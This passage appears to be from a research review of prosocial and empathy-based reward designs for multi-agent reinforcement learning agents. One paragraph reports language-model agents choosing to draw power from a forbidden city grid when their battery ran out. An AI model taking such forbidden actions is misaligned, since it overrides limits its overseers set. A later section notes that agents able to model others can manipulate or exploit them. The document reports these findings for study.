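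In three training runs of each version, the selfish agents survived longer at first, but after about a million steps the agents with the penalty survived longer on average. The penalty may have hurt early on because agents that still moved mostly at random kept incurring it without being able to connect it to their actions. Collins and colleagues used a single set of game and training parameters, and they note that better-tuned selfish agents might close the gap. They also designed the game so that sharing berries benefits both agents in the long run. The penalty may therefore have helped the agents find a strategy that was already in their interest, which is easier than getting them to accept a loss.

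This approach avoids the start-up problem because the penalty applies even if the partner no longer expected help. But the designers have to specify by hand what counts as needing help and being able to give it. This is easy to do with berries and energy levels, but much harder in a game like Harvest, where helping means leaving apples alone. Collins is investigating a more general test based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the future state of its environment.

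Whatever benchmark defines disappointment, an agent that learns from reward will disappoint its partner whenever the gain exceeds the guilt penalty. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a related problem in language-model agents that were given instructions about guilt in their prompts but were not trained with a guilt reward. When their shared battery ran out, some agents decided to draw power from a forbidden city grid, noting in advance that they would feel guilty and planning to help others afterwards. Agents did not plan this way in another version of the experiment, where guilt set in only after the violation.

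## Giving weight to what others earn

The simplest social term adds a share of others' rewards to the agent's own. Mohamed and colleagues call it "pure benevolence". Unlike guilt and inequity penalties, it doesn't depend on what a partner expected or who is ahead. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial weight w above 2/3 made cooperation the best choice whatever the partner did. In longer games, the weight also affects which equilibrium the agents reach and how well they can learn.

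### How one prosocial hunter can be enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer write this reward as a weighted average, (1 − s) times the agent's own reward plus s times its partner's. At s = 0 the agent is selfish, at s = 0.5 it weights both rewards equally (the same as w = 1), and at s = 1 it ignores its own reward. They tested it on Stag Hunts.

In their payoff-table game, where hunting alone gives g, an agent should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least

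p* = (1 − s)(1 − g)/(2 − g)

With g = −4, raising s from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 5/6 to 5/12. The prosocial agent needs less confidence that its partner will hunt because it now gives weight to its partner's payoff, and if it forages while the partner hunts, the partner loses 4.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any Stag Hunt, making either player more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, the set of starting beliefs from which learners end up hunting together. The effect can be large. Suppose g = −4 and each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

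| Players | Sure to end up hunting | Sure to end up foraging | Depends on how fast each player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| One with s = 0.5 | 10% | 35% | 56% |
| Both with s = 0.5 | 34% | 17% | 49% |

One prosocial agent can be enough. If it hunts regularly, a selfish partner learns to hunt too, because hunting is the best reply to a hunter. In the simulations, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success. The prosocial agent's own extrinsic reward also rose on average, so even a designer interested only in that agent's extrinsic reward may want to make it prosocial.

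If s is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome, even if only one agent is prosocial. The required s depends on how much a lone hunter helps its partner. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a lone hunter does help its partner, and any w above 2 is enough. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, it doesn't, and no finite w is enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values of s above 0.5. Up to 0.5, an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains at least as much. Above 0.5, it may give up more than its partner gains, which reduces their joint total.

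A single prosocial agent has less influence in some larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the Stag Hunt on a network, each choosing one action to use with all its neighbours. Making the central agent of a star network prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt, but one prosocial agent had little effect when all the agents were connected to each other. The agents also coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, even when all five were prosocial. Each player's reward in this game is a multiple of the lowest effort anyone makes, minus the player's own effort. Extra effort helps others only if it comes from the one player making the lowest effort, so the social term rarely gives anyone a reason to raise their effort first.

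Chance encounters also affect whether one prosocial agent helps. In one grid game, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. One prosocial agent helped in this game because agents wandering at random often came across mature plants. Once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. In the grid-world Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference because it learned to avoid the stag, as a selfish agent does.

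### Social value orientation as a target

Social value orientation is an angle psychologists use to describe how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. An angle of 0° means caring only about one's own reward, 90° means caring only about other people's, and 45° means caring about both equally. Negative angles describe competitive people, who want others to earn less. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses the same scale to write personas for language models that lead simulated groups.

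There are two ways to turn the angle into a reward. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use it to set weights. With r̄ for the average reward of the other agents, an agent with angle θ receives

rᵢ·cos θ + r̄·sin θ

This is equivalent to a prosocial weight of tan θ, which is 1 at 45°, about 3.7 at 75° and about −0.27 at −15°.

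McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the angle as a target and penalize the agent for missing it:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − κ·|θ_target − arctan(r̄/rᵢ)|

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty, and the angle comes from reward traces, as in Hughes and colleagues' method. Suppose an agent's trace is 6 and the others' average is 2. The observed angle is arctan(2/6), or about 18°. If the agent's target is 45°, it misses by about 27°, or 0.46 radians. With κ = 0.2 and angles in radians, it loses about 0.09 per step. If its target is 90°, it misses by about 72° and loses 0.25 per step.

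The weights and the target can favour different outcomes. If the agent's trace falls from 6 to 2 and the others' average stays at 2, the observed angle becomes 45°. An agent with a 45° target then no longer receives a penalty, although nobody else has gained. With the weights, the same change counts only as a loss. A 45° target, the equal-split target Demir and colleagues tested, is therefore closer to inequity aversion than to a prosocial weight of 1. Because the target depends only on a ratio, it also treats two agents with traces of 0.1 the same as two agents with traces of 20.

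### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. In the uniform populations, every agent had the same target (0°, 45° or 90°). In the mixed populations, targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

| Population | Average target | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
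|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a uniform 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup, probably because equal rewards meet that target even when they are very small. Uniform altruists, with a target of 90°, had the highest collective return in Harvest, but a few agents collected most of it. Even if every agent aims to leave the apples to others, some agents must eat them for anyone to earn a reward. Most agents settled into supporting roles, while a minority specialized in eating, contrary to their own target.

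The collective return doesn't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. In Harvest, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They conclude that diversity prevents agents from becoming so specialized.

The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it appears from these numbers. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed 75° group may have done well because 75° is a better target than 90°. A fairer test compares more varied groups with less varied groups that have the same average. In Harvest, greater variation seemed to help slightly when the average was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Cleanup, where the mixed groups had their most impressive result, the same test found no significant effect (p = 0.30).

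The link between an agent's target and its behaviour is clearer. McKee and colleagues studied one successful mixed population in each game. In Harvest, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents, which spread out the harvesting. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and more often left for the river while they could still see apples. On average, though, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

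### Combining altruism with fairness

A prosocial weight doesn't stop one agent from doing all the work, and a preference for equality doesn't ensure that anyone works. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Yu Wei and colleagues at the University of Tokyo combine the two. The paper went online in July 2026, but its header names a conference held in May 2022, so the experiments probably date from around then. For two agents, the formula is

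u = (a·Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a)·Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter a is the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower a means more altruism. The parameter ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, it depends more and more on whichever agent has less. (The paper says that agents ignore inequity at ρ = 0, but according to the formula this happens at ρ = 1.)

Suppose a = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, and 10 apples are available. If each agent gets 5, the utility is 5 for any ρ. If the partner gets all 10, the utility is 7 at ρ = 1, so the agent would rather give everything away. At ρ = 0.2, the value used in Cleanup, the utility of giving everything away is only about 1.7, so the agent prefers an equal split.

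Because agents rarely earn rewards on the same step, Wei and colleagues apply this formula to returns instead. For each step, they calculate each agent's discounted return from that point on, combine the returns with the formula and use the result to adjust the policy. The agents learn to raise the utility they can expect from future returns, without needing reward traces. However, by the second half of an episode, the result no longer reflects who cleaned in the first half.

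Pairs of agents played the version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time, and each method had ten training runs.

| Method | Collective reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Joint reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

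Pairs trained on joint reward used the cleaning beam almost as often in total as the altruism-and-fairness pairs, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. With the ordinary, reliable beam, both agents in the altruism-and-fairness pairs cleaned in only six of ten runs, perhaps because one agent could then clean enough alone.

The parameters had the expected effects in Cleanup. Agents cleaned more as the weight on their own return fell, but when that weight was extremely low, work and rewards became very unequal. Lowering ρ made both more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. In the single-seed Harvest experiment, the combined method earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for joint reward and 0.49 for selfish agents.

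### Why full weight on the group's reward is not a cure

If every agent receives the group's total reward as its own, no agent has a reason to defect, so the social dilemma disappears. But learning gets harder, because each agent also receives rewards for work it didn't do.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call these spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. An agent might turn left just as a teammate it can't see scores a point, and then become more likely to turn left again. The problem grows with group size. If the rewards of seven agents vary independently and by similar amounts, the combined reward of one agent's six teammates has about 2.4 times the standard deviation of its own reward.

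The same paper describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and another stops trying. In a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores, the weaker player's shots usually waste a chance that the stronger player might have taken, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. McKee and colleagues use the term for an almost opposite case, in which agents stop collecting rewards themselves and do all the cooperative work. In both cases, the team's total reward may look acceptable even though some members have not learned part of the game.

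*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Cleanup with seven agents. When all seven were trained to maximize the group's total return, only two learned to eat apples. The rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. When they were trained on a fairer objective, the sum of the logarithms of their returns, all seven ate similar amounts and the group ate about 120. The agents trained to maximize the total must have failed to find a good policy, since the fairer objective led to a higher total.

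Full weight on the group's reward doesn't always fail this badly. Guo and colleagues' agents did far better in Cleanup with a common reward than with their own. Xu and colleagues used episodes of only 100 steps and trained for 300,000 steps, which may have left the agents too little time to learn who was responsible for what.

Sunehag and colleagues' own remedy is to have the agents learn how much each contributes. Their method estimates the team's future reward as the sum of one estimate per agent, each based on what that agent observes and does. In their two-player games, this worked much better than having each agent learn independently from the team's reward. But the agents have to train together, so the method doesn't suit agents whose designers work separately.

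### Keeping some self-interest

Agents can avoid part of the problem by giving their own reward extra weight, which makes the effects of their actions easier to detect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much self-interest agents can keep while still cooperating. Each of seven agents kept a fraction of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The researchers started with selfish agents and lowered the fraction in stages.

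In Commons Harvest, the collective return was 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their reward and 540 when they kept 29 per cent, and sharing more didn't raise it further. In Cleanup, the best result came when agents kept 25 per cent. Treating everyone's reward equally would mean keeping 14 per cent. At the best levels, another agent's reward counted 40 to 50 per cent as much as the agent's own. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without the gradual stages, the agents again did better at these levels than with an equal share in both games.

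Xu and colleagues' results also support this. Even with their fairer objective, agents did best when they gave others' rewards 70 per cent of the weight they gave their own, and worst when they weighted both equally.

Partial weights don't ensure that agents share the work, though. After training with reward sharing, one of Willis and colleagues' agents became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. It still did reasonably well because the others gave it part of their rewards. A social term doesn't transfer any reward between agents, so an agent in the same position would have an extrinsic return of zero, however high the reward it learned from.

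Weights also do not protect an agent from a selfish partner. Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma, then trained a selfish newcomer against them. The newcomer learned to defect against everyone, because each of the four either always cooperated or always defected, and defecting was the best reply to both. Under the same procedure in a Stag Hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators. A fixed weight can therefore be enough when cooperation is also in the partner's interest, but otherwise the agent's generosity has to depend on what its partner does.

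## Inferring what others value in order to avoid harming them

The agents with a prosocial weight described so far could read other agents' rewards directly. A robot that shares a room with a cat can't do this, so it has to infer what is good or bad for the cat. One approach is projection, where the learner estimates what the other's situation would be worth to itself. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the other's behavior and infers rewards that would explain it. In most of the experiments below, only one agent learns and the others follow fixed policies. The aim is usually to protect or help a bystander while still completing a task.

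### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based an early projection method on the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. Their agent, Empathic DQN, learns an ordinary value function Q(s, a), which estimates its own return from taking action a in state s. It also learns an empathic value function, Q_emp, and uses this one to choose its actions. After each step, it updates Q_emp as follows:

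1. It computes the usual target for its own value, y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), from its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It constructs an imaginary state s̃′, in which it and the other have swapped positions.
3. It uses its own Q to estimate what the other's position would be worth to itself.
4. It moves Q_emp(s, a) towards σ·y + (1 − σ)·γ·max Q(s̃′, a′).

The selfishness weight σ is 1 for an ordinary learner and 0 for an agent that considers only the other. (The paper calls it β.)

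In the first test, a robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays operational, up to 500 steps. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends, and if the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot benefits from removing it. Suppose the robot expects a return of 100 with the cat gone and 90 with it present, and gives the position of a harmed cat a value of 0. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, harming the cat is worth 100σ and sparing it is worth 90, so the robot spares the cat if σ is below 0.9.

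In the experiment, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived less well, because the cat remained a threat, but they eventually found ways to survive without harming it. A robot with a hand-written penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm, but its designers had to anticipate that harm.

The second test is about hoarding. A robot and a person who moves at random collect nine batteries, and each earns 1 for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, and so on. A collector who takes all nine earns 5.4, while a five–four split is worth 7.4 in total. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller return divided by the sum of both returns. Equality was highest at σ = 0.5. The robot hoarded batteries at σ = 1 and took fewer than the person at σ = 0.25.

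The designers hand-coded the position swap, and it works even when the robot cannot see the cat. Both tests also suit projection unusually well, because injuries and batteries affect the other agent just as they affect the robot.

### When the other has different needs

Bussmann and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a robot earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat gets no such benefit. Suppose plugging in is worth 10 to the robot, a shock costs the cat 50, and pushing the cat to the socket costs the robot 1. Under projection, the robot assumes the cat would also gain 10. If σ is the weight the robot puts on its own reward, it values the push at 10(1 − σ) − σ, which is positive whenever σ is below about 0.91. A robot that cares this much about the cat would therefore electrocute it, while an entirely selfish one would leave it alone. The newer method of Mohamed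 and colleagues has the same limit. They note that if agents have different reward functions, the learner estimates what it would receive in the other's place.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest some remedies. The robot could project only negative rewards onto others, following the silver rule of not doing to others what you wouldn't want done to you. It would have no reason to push the cat to the socket, but it still wouldn't see any danger if the cat wandered there on its own. The robot could also follow the platinum rule and treat others as they want to be treated, which requires learning what they want. Others could also signal when something has hurt them, although the first signal would come too late to prevent that injury.

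In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) train an agent to help others without assuming that they share its goals. The agent generates many random reward functions and learns a value function for each from its own experience. It then earns a reward for actions that, compared with doing nothing, raise the value of the other's position, averaged over all these functions. Someone stuck in a vat can't reach anything, so freeing them helps no matter what they want. A second term penalizes the agent for actions that lower the value of its own position, which discourages needless damage.

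The test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child. Tong and colleagues' agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step and gets no extrinsic reward for a rescue. In each of the four layouts with a trapped person, it rescued them at least 99.5 per cent of the time. An ordinary deep Q-learner did so 98.7 per cent of the time when the vat was on its shortest route, but at most 3.5 per cent in the other layouts. In a layout with nobody to rescue, Tong and colleagues' agent left 99 per cent of the vats intact, while the ordinary learner left 4 per cent.

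Empathic DQN also did poorly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy isn't strong enough, but the update rule suggests a more specific reason. The target for Q_emp uses the other's position only one step ahead, and the learner's own part of the target assumes selfish behaviour after that. A step towards the vat leaves the person just as trapped as before, so the agent gets no credit for it, and empathy affects its choice only when it is already close enough to smash the vat.

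Random reward functions don't solve the socket problem either. All the random rewards lie between 0 and 1, so nothing counts as painful. A shock that hurt the cat but left it free to move would not change the estimate. The method also depends on relevant experience, so Tong and colleagues let the agent fall into vats itself to learn what being trapped is like.

### Reading values from behaviour

*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) proposed an early way to infer another agent's values from behaviour. In the experiment, two agents act at the same time and jointly determine the next state. The learner can't see the other agent's rewards or actions. It repeats the same action in a given state for a while and counts how often that state comes up again. If the other agent likes the result, it will steer back to that state, so the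 learner treats this frequency as the action's value to the other agent and adds it to its own reward. The other agent then received almost as much reward as when the learner was given the other agent's true rewards. The learner itself got less reward, which Potapov and Rodionov accept because its main goal was to help the other agent.

Inferring what others value by counting how often they visit a state only works if they can come and go. A person who cannot leave a vat is there at every step, so a learner that counts visits would infer that they like it.

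Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a more general form of inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent first fits a value function under which the actions it has seen the other take look like the best ones. It then works backwards to the rewards. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

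r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·max Q(s′, a′)

The learner scales the inferred rewards to the same overall size as its own, then trains on σ times its own reward plus 1 − σ times the other agent's. The weight σ is 1/(1 + e^(−cρ)), where c sets the sensitivity and ρ compares the two agents' prospects after the action. If the other agent would be worse off than the learner, ρ is negative and the learner becomes less selfish.

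They tested this in Pac-Man, where the learner gets a reward of 50 for harming a ghost that is trying to kill it. Sympathetic agents harmed the ghost less often than selfish ones and also won more games, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn. With c = 1 in the smallest maze, σ averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. The method is meant to keep ρ between −1 and 1, which would limit σ to between 0.27 and 0.73. The 0.86 average exceeds that limit, so the agent's predictions of the next state were probably inaccurate.

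The inferred rewards were less convincing than the behaviour. In the smallest maze, the ghost appeared to lose 290 when Pac-Man harmed it, but also 257 for every step it took. In another game, the learner could open a door for another agent that needed to get through. In a layout where the other agent was locked in and benefited immediately, the learner inferred that the open door was worth 10.8 to that agent. The inferred value was −2.3 in a layout where only one of the agent's pellets was behind the door, so the benefit often came later.

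Such errors are hard to avoid because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If someone walks from A to B, they may like B or dislike A. The potential-based bonuses described earlier leave the best policy unchanged, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether another agent is receiving them.

### Translating the other's view

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) narrows down the other agent's possible rewards by combining inference with projection. It assumes that for anything the other agent values, there is something the learner values about as much. For example, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

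In EMOTE, an "imagination network" takes the other's view of the game and alters it. The altered view goes into a copy of the learner's own value function. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (difference between the original and altered views)

The network therefore looks for a small change that would make the learner act as the other agent did. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. The other agent moves left towards a red pellet, but in its place the learner would move down towards a green one. If the network swaps the two colours, the learner would also move left. The learner's own value for a green pellet then estimates a red pellet's value to the other agent. Finally, the method extracts rewards from these values with the same formula as before.

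The tests of EMOTE use four games, some assistive and some adversarial. In the assistive games, the learner can press a button that opens a door for the other agent, but loses 1 point for doing so. In the adversarial games, the other agent can harm the learner, who then loses 50 points, and the game ends. Pressing a button reverses the roles for a while, and the learner then earns 10 points for harming the other agent. In the 2024 version of *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues compare selfish agents, the earlier sympathetic agents, two forms of EMOTE (altering each square separately or the whole view at once) and a translation written by hand.

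| | Selfish | Sympathetic | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: opened door | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 2: opened door | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial 1: harmed other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 1: won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: harmed other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
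| Adversarial 2: won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE's clearest success was in the first adversarial game, where it at least halved the harm rate with little loss in wins. The sympathetic agents did almost as much harm as the selfish ones because they failed to infer that harm was bad for the other agent. In the second adversarial game, EMOTE avoided harm no better than the sympathetic agents but won more often. Both won less often than the selfish agents, which won 73 per cent of the time.

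In these games, as in the socket example, the learner is rewarded for something that harms another agent. But the learner also loses 50 when the other agent harms it, so its own reward already penalizes this kind of harm. The imagination network even learned to reverse the button's status, so that the other agent in danger looked like the learner in danger. The results don't show what would happen with a harm that the learner has never suffered.

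In the second assistive game, EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the hand-written translation. Its altered views sometimes showed the button as one of the learner's own pellets, since the other agent often walked towards the door behind the button. The learner may have pressed the button so often because it mistakenly inferred that the other agent liked the button itself.

EMOTE's advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was small in a game with three agents. Agents using the better version of EMOTE ate an average of 1.75 pellets belonging to one of the other agents, compared with 1.87 to 2.29 for three older methods and 2.38 for selfish agents, with margins of error of about 0.35.

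Senadeera and colleagues emphasize that EMOTE infers a single set of rewards. It can do this because it assumes that the other agent's preferences are about as strong as the learner's. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, because an agent's best policy would be the same if all its rewards were ten times larger. The researchers also acknowledge that the method struggles if the other agent has more complex goals than the learner, or goals that the learner has no counterpart for, such as exploring when the learner only collects things.

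### Projection or inference

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the other agent acts effectively to get what it wants. The cat in Bussmann and colleagues' test moved at random, so its behaviour revealed nothing about what was bad for it, yet projection still protected it. A trapped person can't show a preference for being free. Someone who walks onto thin ice without noticing would seem to want to fall in, whereas a learner that had once fallen through ice could recognize the danger. Inference is more useful when the other agent can act freely, knows what it is doing and wants something the learner doesn't. For example, a cat that avoids sockets after one shock shows the robot that sockets are bad for cats, which projection gets wrong.

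Bussmann and colleagues suggest starting with projection when the learner meets a new kind of agent, and combining it with inverse reinforcement learning. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) built a similar system in *Artificial Empathy*. It starts with the neural networks of an agent that has learned one task, and adjusts them to explain what it observes in another. A penalty keeps the networks close to where they started. The system also has to work out which parts of a scene are agents, which the other methods take as given.

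In their test, the starting agent had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. The system then watched an agent that headed for the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. After 35 episodes, it could imitate the edge-seeking agent and perform almost as well. It had therefore revised its assumptions about the goal and ignored the decoy. This is promising, but the test was small, and the system doesn't yet use what it learns to help or spare anyone. It might also overlook some of those who need protection, because Bussmann and colleagues' cat moved at random, just as the decoy did.

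### Separating what agents want from how much they care

Inferring what agents value is harder when they have social motives. Suppose a chef blocks a cooking pot to annoy a colleague. An observer who assumes that the chef has no social motives might conclude that it enjoys standing by the pot. A helpful robot that made this mistake would then make room for the chef there.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) try to separate an agent's own wants from its concern for others. They assume that each agent maximizes its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. The observer has to infer each agent's altruism, λ.

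Observing an agent in one group often isn't enough to tell its own reward apart from its concern for others. Suppose a chef acts as if handing over an onion were worth 1 to it, and its partner gains 2 from the onion. The chef may enjoy handing over onions (its own reward is 1 and the weight λ on its partner's reward is 0), or it may care about its partner (its own reward is 0 and λ = 0.5). If the chef stops handing over onions when its partner has no use for them, the second explanation is right.

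Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for cases where the observer doesn't know anyone's rewards in advance. With just one more agent than the game has places for, the observer can recover every λ exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, if it sees each agent in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behaviour. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, care equally about everyone and play a noisy form of equilibrium.

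In random three-player games, the researchers' best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it used four groups and 0.352 when it used one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another of their methods had an error of only 0.059 with one group, but it assumes that players follow the same noisy equilibrium the researchers used to generate the behaviour, so it may do worse with people.

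They also tested whether an AI partner could use the inferred rewards to help. Three slightly spiteful chefs worked in pairs in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. An AI learned from their behaviour, then took one chef's place, with its level of altruism set by the researchers. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the AI affected its partner almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. With rewards from an existing method that used data from only one pair, making the AI more altruistic didn't help its partner and sometimes made things worse.

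An accurate model of what others want can also be used to harm them. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method worked just as well when they gave the AI strongly negative altruism, so that it obstructed its partner. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) warns that the abilities that help an agent cooperate could also help it manipulate others. In its experiments, agents that predicted their partners well but cared little about them were able to exploit highly empathic ones.

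## Judging how others are doing without seeing their rewards

Most social terms require the other agents' numerical rewards, which are rarely available outside a simulation. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, rival carmakers' self-driving vehicles have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Psychologists use the term "cognitive empathy" for estimating how another is doing. They distinguish it from motivational empathy, which in a learning agent means its own reward or learning depends on how another agent is doing.

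### Knowing about a partner's need and being affected by it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the two kinds of empathy separately. Each agent has an energy level and a drive D, which measures how far that level is from its target. The agent's reward at each step is the drop in D since the previous step, times a constant.

The simplest game is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes it to a partner that can't act. Energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four possessors: one that cared only about its own energy, one that could also see its partner's energy, one whose drive included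 half of its partner's, and one with both additions. With the coupling, the possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + 0.5·D_partner

An agent's drive is about 3.0 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If a high-energy possessor passes food instead of eating it, the possessor has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, the possessor gains nothing in return, whether or not it can see its partner. With coupling, feeding a low-energy partner reduces the possessor's drive by about 1.47.

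The learned behaviour fits this calculation. Possessors without coupling didn't learn to keep their partners fed, even if they could see their partners' energy, and episodes stayed short. Coupled possessors kept both agents fed. Those that could see their partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low, while the others passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it.

The coupling is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 0.5, because reward is a change in drive and adding half the partner's drive therefore has the same effect as adding half the partner's reward. It is not surprising that seeing the partner's energy wasn't enough, since the possessor's reward didn't depend on the partner and the partner could do nothing in return.

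Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a game where both agents move around a field and an accident can leave either one unable to move until the other feeds it. The agents could in principle help each other out of self-interest, but each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, help that far in the future is worth almost nothing.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing game with a hand-written controller that doesn't learn. Helping stopped when Sanyal fed the coupling a wrong reading of the partner's energy, so the controller was responding to the partner's need and not just to an extra number. When moving and staying alive used more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tested led to a rescue.

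*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* tests prediction and concern for the partner separately, using agents that plan their moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs that predicted each other's moves but gave no weight to each other's payoffs never cooperated. Pairs with the same ability to predict, but with a weight of 0.6 on the partner's payoff and 0.4 on their own, cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Prediction mattered more with a partner that reciprocates. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, agents with a weight of 0.3 on the partner's payoff cooperated 47 per cent of the time when they considered only the current round, and 95 per cent when they looked one round further.

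### Reading a partner's energy from its expression

In a further test by Yoshida and Man, the possessor cannot directly observe its partner's energy. The same fixed neural network, with random weights, turns each agent's energy into five visible numbers, which stand in for a facial expression. The possessor trains a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its partner's expression.

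In a game where the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, a coupled possessor with a trained decoder kept both agents alive for about 2,150 steps on average. When it could also observe its partner's expression or decoded energy, they survived for 2,600 to 2,800 steps. Without coupling, they survived for about 350.

Coupled possessors with an untrained decoder still kept both agents alive for an average of 1,100 to 1,600 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. This may be because even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy, so feeding the partner may happen to lower the drive the possessor estimates. The averages are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of about 800 steps either way.

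### Applying one's own reward model to others

Mohamed and colleagues use the same idea to estimate rewards in social dilemmas. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. Agents share no networks, exchange no messages, and act only on their own observations.

Agent i learns a reward model fᵢ, which predicts its own reward from its observation o, its action a and its next observation o′. Training reduces the model's squared error on the agent's own experience. The agent then applies the model to what happened to agent j:

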